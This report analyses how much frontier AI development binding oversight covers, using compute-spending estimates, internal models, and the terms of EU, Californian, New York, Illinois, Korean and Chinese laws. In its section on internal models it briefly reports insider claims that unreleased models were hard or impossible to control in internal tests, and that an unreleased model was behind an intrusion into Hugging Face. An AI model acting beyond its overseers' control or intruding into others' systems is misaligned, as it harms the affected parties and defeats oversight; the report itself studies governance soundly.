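Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, mainly from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The documents also listed $1 billion for research computing, but this was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the cost was spread over two years, and so put the actual 2024 cost at $2 billion and total research and development spending at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips had run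 for 90 to 165 days.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. The estimate is rough, partly because the investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year were projections. It also assumes that the research charge covered two years. The share would be 12% if the charge covered one year and 8% if it covered three.

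Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their research spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about three months later.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
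| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

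These figures give an upper limit on the share of research that a rule on released models can cover. A rule that applied only to the final run of every released model would have covered about 10% of OpenAI's research spending, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. In the invented example, released models account for 6 of the 48 units of research compute, or 12.5%, which is in the same range.

The limit is somewhat higher when measured in FLOP rather than dollars. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they perform fewer operations per hour of chip time. If experiments performed half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% to about 18% and MiniMax's from 23% to 37%, so most of the research would still be outside the rule.

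Kumar and Manning's forecasts assume that training models for release would take 40% of the world's AI computing in 2025 and 2026. That is much too high unless OpenAI was very unusual. In 2024, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took about 7% of its computing budget, which includes the $1.8 billion for running models.

#### Anthropic's compute

Anthropic now spends far more on compute than OpenAI did in 2024. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Denain and Wu's cost formula gives a sense of how little of this a single final run would need. It divides the number of operations by what a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price:

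$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

With their ranges for pretraining (15 to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), 10^26 FLOP would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. That is 1 to 6% of Anthropic's spending in one quarter, and most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's spending includes serving customers, its chips differ from the ones in the formula, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Even so, it would take many final runs of this size to account for most of the spending.

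In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of how it allocates its compute, which it described as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic expects the figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier development. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

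#### Whether experiments belong in the total

Whether it matters that a law exempts experiments depends on the purpose of oversight. If the purpose is to check the systems that people use, there is a good argument that the exemption matters little, because most experiments are harmless, such as small test runs that are later discarded. The argument is weaker if governments also care about how fast AI advances, because developers use experiments to find out which new methods work.

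Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

where labour includes work done by AI. Under this formula, doubling research compute with the same labour speeds up progress by about 37%. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that allowing for this lowers AI's part to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on the exact equation. If it is right, a measure based only on final runs omits one of the main causes of progress.

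Including research compute requires a definition of research. Dean and Larsen count as "capabilities" work anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In their example of what a company might disclose, this work takes 64% of compute, and another 2% serves customers but also produces training data. Other customer use takes 19%, idle chips account for 7%, and safety classifiers and other research take 4% each. Some activities are hard to classify. Reinforcement learning, for example, runs a model many times to see which answers earn a reward. Dean and Larsen log those runs as internal inference, although they are part of training.

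Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition of capabilities work that leaves room for safety research and products, although counting everything an AI company does would be simplest. In doubtful cases, they would still rather count too much than too little, because they want to limit capabilities research and a company under such a limit would have a reason to relabel its work. Erring in the same direction when measuring oversight coverage would overstate the total amount of frontier development and so understate the share that is covered.

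The total can also change without any change in the law. In a second illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20% of its compute on capabilities instead of 66%. If its total compute and its final runs stayed the same, a rule on final runs would cover more than three times as large a share of its capabilities research.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes a similar proposal for audited reports and warns that a company could evade almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody monitors. A company could evade an inventory of research compute the same way, so the inventory has to start from all the chips the company controls, including rented ones.

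### Models that stay inside the company

Internal models are the hardest part of frontier development to count, and omitting them can greatly change the measured coverage. In the example, leaving A3 out of the total raises the share of final-run compute that the rule covers from 42% to 83%.

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had models in A3's position. The charts that Kaplan published on 4 December include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. Anthropic had released none of them, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart in November that includes an unreleased model from that month.

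*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives insider accounts of the same gap from more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources are anonymous, and some want development to stop, but the companies' own charts support the claim that stronger models exist.

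A model can have large effects without reaching a customer. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased model was behind the Hugging Face intrusion. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left that incident outside regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

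Public counts leave out unreleased models because researchers compile them from announcements, papers and tests of models they can use. Kumar and Manning forecast only released models. Denain and Wu's final-run figures also cover only released models, so the cost of training any others falls in the rest of the research budget. A company's chart can reveal that an internal model exists, but it may not show how much compute the model used, which researchers need to know to add it to the total.

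McCandlish's disclosure concerns the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, so it does not fill this gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the figure applies to "most" of the released models, so the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The compute of the three internal models is even less certain.

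A share based on released models can also stay the same while oversight declines. If company A trains another internal model, A4, with 6.0 units of compute, the rule still covers 83% of the compute behind released models, but its coverage of all final-run compute falls from 42% to 28%.

How serious this is depends on how long companies hold their models back. If they release each one after a few months, a count of released models will lag, but later editions of the measure can add the missing models to earlier years. Mills reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did so, customers might see only products built on those models, and the count would never include the models themselves.

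Counting internal models would also require a rule for which ones qualify. Every experiment produces a trained model of some kind, and counting them all would obscure the few that matter. A sensible test would include an internal model once staff use it in their ordinary work, or once it outperforms the company's best released model. Until companies report such models, any figure for released models should be labeled "released", and any estimate of the whole frontier should be a range.

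### A fixed or a moving frontier

Kumar and Manning compare a frontier defined by a fixed compute threshold with one that moves with the leading model. They forecast that the number of new models above a fixed threshold will grow faster each year. If the frontier instead includes only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

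The moving frontier is steadier because developers have divided their training compute among large and small models in much the same way each year. If *M* is the compute of the year's largest released model, Kumar and Manning's data imply that the share of training compute in models above a threshold *T* is approximately

$$1 - \left(\frac{T}{M}\right)^{k}$$

with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, this gives about 90% whatever the size of that run. The figure for 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest model, was also 90%. With a fixed threshold, the share rises as *M* grows. If the threshold starts at half the size of the largest run and *k* is 1, models above it account for 50% of training compute in the first year. If the largest run then grows fourfold each year, the figure is 88% a year later and 97% the year after. Coverage of training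 compute would nearly double without legislators doing anything.

How the frontier is defined also affects the trend in the share of models covered. In the table below, a successor replaces each of the five invented models every year. In one version, each successor uses four times as much compute as the model it replaces. In the other, better algorithms make each successor more capable with a quarter of the compute. The rule still covers released models above 10^26 FLOP. The fixed frontier includes models of at least 10^25 FLOP, and the moving frontier includes models within a factor of ten of the largest, internal models included.

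| Year | Compute grows: fixed frontier | Compute grows: moving frontier | Compute shrinks: fixed frontier | Compute shrinks: moving frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 5 covered | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | no models left | 0 of 4 |

When compute grows, coverage of the fixed frontier doubles from 40% to 80%. Part of the rise comes from C1's successors, which pass 10^26 FLOP in year 2 but are still 30 times smaller than the leader. The moving frontier excludes them, so its coverage stops rising at 75%. When compute shrinks, the fixed frontier is empty by year 3, although AI is more capable than ever. The moving frontier still contains four models, but the rule covers none of them.

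Real development has some of both patterns. Kumar and Manning cite a four- to fivefold annual increase in the training compute of frontier models over the past decade, but by 2026 Anthropic was advancing the frontier with some models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

A moving frontier based on compute also has weaknesses. One exceptionally large training run can push every other model out. If company A trained a model with 100 units, the cut-off would rise to 10 and only that model would count as frontier. If the model trained with the most compute is secret, outsiders cannot tell where the cut-off is. In the example, it is 0.6 units with A3 included and 0.3 without it. A moving frontier based on capability would handle efficient training better, but it depends on the imprecise scores described above and on access to internal models.

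A fixed cutoff is better for legal thresholds and for planning a regulator's workload. But to measure whether oversight is keeping up with the most capable systems, the frontier should be defined relative to the leading model, preferably by capability. The total should also include developers' internal models, even if their number can only be estimated.

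## What to count as binding oversight

On 5 December 2026, New York had a frontier AI law that no company had to obey until January. California had a law in force but no programme of inspections. The EU could demand a company's documents, test its models and fine it. The five-model example marks each model as either under the rule or not, which would treat these three laws alike. It is more informative to record four levels of oversight:

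- *In scope*: the model or its developer meets the definitions in an enacted law.
- *Under a duty*: the law already requires the developer to do something about the model, such as assess its risks.
- *Subject to checks*: an authority or independent auditor can obtain evidence beyond what the developer chooses to report.
- *Liable to a penalty*: an authority could punish a breach today.

The coverage share usually shrinks from one level to the next, but not always. Large developers in California, for example, face penalties but no routine checks. It also matters whether anyone has used the power to check or penalize. An unused power can still deter, so it belongs in the measure, but the number of models that an outsider has examined is worth publishing alongside the coverage share.

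### The EU AI Act

The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to providers of models with systemic risk, whatever the provider's revenue. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can also designate models below that threshold. According to CSIS, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

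The AI Office gained its powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains these powers article by article. The Office can request documents, evaluate a model and demand access to it, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and that a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

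The Office has begun to use these powers, but on a small scale. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. The models on the EU market are therefore subject to checks, in that officials could examine them, but officials have probably examined few.

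Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 are in scope, but their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to some of the largest models, including all three that CSIS names as above 10^26 FLOP (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4).

The Act exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, models that serve only scientific research, and research and testing before a model reaches the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Under a recital in the Act's preamble, a model does not count as on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. In the five-model example, company A's unreleased A3 would probably fall outside the Act unless A relied on it to provide a product.

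### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It distinguishes two kinds of company, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

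SB 53 applies to smaller frontier developers as well as the large ones that pass the revenue test, although CSIS describes it as covering only the large ones. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they assess and reduce this risk, and they must publish summaries of their assessments with each new model.

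Only large developers can incur the law's civil penalties, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

SB 53 covers internal use much more clearly than the EU's law. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using frontier models inside the company, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. A3 would therefore be under a duty in California, but experiments below 10^26 FLOP would not.

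Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify": companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 provides much more for company disclosure than for government verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a company's summary. The attorney general could seek evidence in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to bring one.

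New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The compute threshold and revenue test match California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does differ from SB 53 in several ways:

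- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, not 15 days.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.
- Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and a new state office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

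The list will be useful for measurement because it will officially record which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. It will not name their models.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same compute threshold, revenue test and penalties as New York's law. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe.

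Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the developer must give the auditor unredacted documents but may ban note-taking and copying, and the state receives only a redacted report, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

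### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet criteria set by the science ministry. Companies must identify and reduce risks over the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and report to the ministry. These duties apply regardless of revenue, although large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced it would impose none for at least the first year. The Act is written for companies that offer AI products and services, so a model used only inside the company probably falls outside it.

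China has no law specifically for frontier models. Its main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of compute or revenue. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent prohibited content. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service, and data and cybersecurity laws provide for fines. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover research or internal use.

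Whether China's rules count depends on what the measure is for, just as it does for fuel taxes in measures of carbon pricing. Chinese authorities check many services before launch, which is more than California does, but they look mainly at content and data, not at catastrophic risk. Suppose company C in the five-model example were Chinese and offered C1 to the public in China. Counting China's rules would then raise the number of released models under a rule from two to three out of four, but those models' share of the compute used for all four would rise only from 83% to 87%.

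The tables summarise the terms of the laws and their status on 5 December 2026.

| Law | Revenue test | Largest fine | Internal use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mostly exempt | Exempt before release |
| California SB 53 | $500 million for the fuller duties | $1 million per violation | Covered above 10^26 FLOP | Only training above 10^26 FLOP |
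| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California | As in California, but universities exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California | As in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None for safety duties | 30 million won | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Depends on the law breached | Exempt | Exempt |

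| Law | Under a duty | Subject to checks | Liable to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models released since August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU, older models | From August 2027 | From August 2027 | From August 2027 |
| California, large developers | Yes | No routine checks | Yes |
| California, smaller frontier developers | Some duties | No routine checks | No |
| New York | From January 2027 | No routine checks | From January 2027 |
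| Illinois | Partly from 2027, fully from 2028 | Audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Fines on hold |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Hard cases

#### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. It is much more specific than the Act. CSIS notes, for example, that signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

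In 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the Act, but they must show in some other way that they meet the obligations covered by the parts of the Code they did not sign. A coverage share should therefore count the models under the Act, whether or not their developers signed the Code.

#### Frameworks that companies write themselves

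California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains. It can change a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a commitment only while the developer keeps it in the framework.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems a reasonable argument about how to design the law. For measurement, a model covered by a framework that such a law requires should count as under a duty, because the company must legally have a framework and follow it. A separate weight should reflect how demanding the duty is.

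#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

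The auditors could well learn more about these companies than any Californian official can. But a company that missed the deadline would not break any law, so the Accord adds nothing to binding coverage. The same applies to the agreements under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from five companies before release. Voluntary checks like these deserve a separate column, since leaving them out would hide real scrutiny.

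On 12 June 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. The directive was binding, but it did not create a continuing duty to assess or report the models' risks, so it should not count as coverage of frontier development.

#### Promises under consumer protection law

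A voluntary promise can have legal force if a company makes it publicly and breaks it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which could include advertising a safeguard that does not exist. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

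The FTC has real powers and can clearly check these companies, but the underlying duty is only to be truthful. A company that never promised to test its models deceives nobody by not testing them, so companies can avoid liability by promising less. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can put the company under an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. It would be sensible to leave public promises out of binding coverage until the FTC has turned one into an order with specific safety duties.

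### California's proposed expansion

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also told state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

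*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. They would have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

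The recommendations are not yet law, so they add nothing to coverage in December 2026. SB 813 and AB 1405 help create a supply of qualified assessors, but a general requirement for frontier developers to use them is still a proposal. If the legislature adopted the whole package, the largest effect would probably be on research. Testing during development and a cap on self-improvement would cover work that is mostly outside current laws until a training run passes 10^26 FLOP.

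### Rules for models and rules for developers

A *model-based rule* attaches duties to each model that meets a definition, while a *developer-based rule* attaches them to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for the developer-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

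Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, among other things, that training compute is becoming a poor guide to which models need attention. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a list of frontier companies to change far more slowly than a list of their models, so legislators would need to update a rule based on companies less often.

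Compute is also hard to define. Developers often train models on text that other models have generated, and a law would have to specify whether to count the compute used to generate it. The law would also have to specify whether to count work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If models eventually keep learning after release, running them could count as training too. States might settle these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever definition kept them below the threshold.

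The most important argument for measuring coverage is that some risks don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithm, which a foreign government then steals and uses to build its own models. Another company might fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none used enough compute to fall under a model-based rule.

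#### The effect on coverage

In the five-model example, the rule on released models above 10^26 FLOP covers 42% of the compute in final training runs. A developer-based rule that applied to everything companies A and B do would cover 98%. But most of that increase comes from including internal models, which a model-based rule could also cover.

| Rule | Share of final-run compute | Share of all research compute |
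|---|---|---|
| Released models above 10^26 FLOP | 42% | 10% |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP, including internal ones | 92% | 23% |
| Everything at companies A and B | 98% | 98% |

The developer-based rule makes a much bigger difference to research, raising coverage from 23% to 98%. Extending a model-based rule to internal use works nearly as well for overseeing finished models, but only the developer-based rule comes close to fully covering how companies make progress.

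The 98% should be read with caution, because a company's duties can have little to do with most of its work. If the law only required companies A and B to appoint a safety officer, it would be misleading to count all their experiments as overseen. A developer-based rule should therefore count as covering research only if its duties apply to research, for example by requiring the company to secure its experimental models or assess the risks of automating its own research.

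#### Objections

A spending test can miss a small company with a dangerous model. CSIS cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more in total. MiniMax and Z.ai would also be well below $1 billion unless their other research costs were far larger than their spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the exemption of smaller companies as an advantage, because it protects start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on the companies that matter most. This is persuasive as long as dangerous capabilities stay expensive, but if they become cheap, the test would exempt some companies with dangerous models.

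Once a developer has published a model's weights, a developer-based rule also fails to cover much smaller firms that modify and deploy the model, because they can do so while spending far less than the threshold. The sample wording for a spending test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a broadly capable model, which leaves much room for legal dispute. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, although a law can address this by combining affiliates' spending, as California's does for revenue.

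Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abolish model-based rules, and they discuss combining them with company-based ones. The American state laws already do this. SB 53 covers a company once it trains a model above the compute threshold, and the revenue test then applies to the company. Most of the duties concern frontier models, but the whistleblower protections also cover employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. In the example, such an employee at company A would be protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from A2, even though A2 is below the threshold. A2 is therefore partly covered by the law.

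### Counting a model under several laws

A model that falls under several laws should count only once, as should a tonne of carbon covered by both a tax and a trading system.

Suppose all four released models in the example are on sale in Europe, and companies A and B both have revenue above $500 million. A law like the EU's would cover the released models, since all are above 10^25 FLOP. A law like California's would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, including the internal one.

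| Law | Models covered | Final-run compute (10^26 FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-style | A1, A2, B1, C1 | 6.0 | 50% |
| State-style | A1, A3, B1 | 11.0 | 92% |
| Both | A1, B1 | 5.0 | 42% |
| At least one | All five | 12.0 | 100% |

Together, the two laws place a duty on models that account for 100% of the compute. The laws' separate shares add up to 142%, but 42% falls under both and should be counted only once. The calculation has to be repeated at each level of oversight. If only the European authority can examine models, for example, 50% of the compute is subject to checks, because nobody outside company A can inspect A3.

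A second state law with the same definitions would add nothing to the 100%. When New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, the number of laws in force will rise but coverage will barely change. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since companies will release the same models across the country. The additional laws still help by letting more than one attorney general act and by providing a backup if a court strikes one law down.

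### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pass a law that overrides all three state laws, which is known as *pre-emption*. CSIS reports that a Trump administration executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, and that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws it considered cumbersome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so coverage would fall only if Congress acted or a court ruled against a state. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

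In the example, removing the state-style law without replacing it would cut the share of final-run compute under a duty from 100% to 50%. The entire drop would come from A3, the internal model. A measure based only on released models would show no change, because the European-style law would still cover all four of them.

A federal law could also preserve coverage or increase it. California and New York let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has judged at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, provided that the standard also required independent audits. The state can even designate federal guidance that is not itself binding. A developer that chooses to follow this guidance and then fails to meet it violates state law.

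If Congress instead replaced the state laws with weaker duties for the same companies, the shares in scope and under a duty might stay the same while the share subject to checks fell. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so a federal law that overrode them in 2027 would cancel the only mandatory audits of frontier developers in the United States before any took place.

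## Which models the legal compute thresholds catch

Whether a model falls under California's frontier rules, or is presumed to fall under the EU's strictest ones, depends on how many operations its training took. Developers often keep this number secret, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their errors can be large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

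One method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data. Developers split training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens,

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* is the number of active parameters.

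The other main method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{rated speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Manufacturers publish their chips' rated speed, but *utilisation*, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, is usually a guess. When Epoch AI analysed what was driving the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models it studied.

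Uncertainty about the number of chips, training time and utilisation combines to make estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute vary about elevenfold. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. Denain and Wu give ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days of training and 15 to 35% utilisation. The lowest values give 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle values 1.9 × 10^26 and the highest 5.0 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 probably passed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the inputs are unlikely to have all been at the bottom of their ranges, but these figures do not prove it.

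Both methods work best for pretraining. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so leaving out the later stages barely changed the estimate. If reinforcement learning now took as much compute as pretraining, an estimate of pretraining alone would be half the true total.

### Counts and forecasts

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. Later counts above 10^25 were 33 in June 2025 and about 18 in May 2026, but they seem to use different criteria, so the counts are not comparable over time. The May 2026 list from CSIS has only GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 above 10^26.

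Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would pass each threshold. They projected how much compute developers would use each year to train models for release, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). By contrast, they forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

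These results are closely connected. In Kumar and Manning's data, the share of training compute in models above a threshold *T* is about 1 − *T*/*M*, where *M* is the compute of the year's largest model. If *S* is the total compute for training released models that year, it follows that the number of new models above the threshold is approximately

$$\frac{S}{M} \times \ln\left(\frac{M}{T}\right)$$

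Each factor of ten in size then contains the same number of models, about 15 a year. If the largest run grows fourfold annually, the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises by about nine each year. The formula also gives a rough check on the forecast. About 28 models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. Adding 15 a year until the end of 2028 gives 83, close to the difference of 84 between the two medians.

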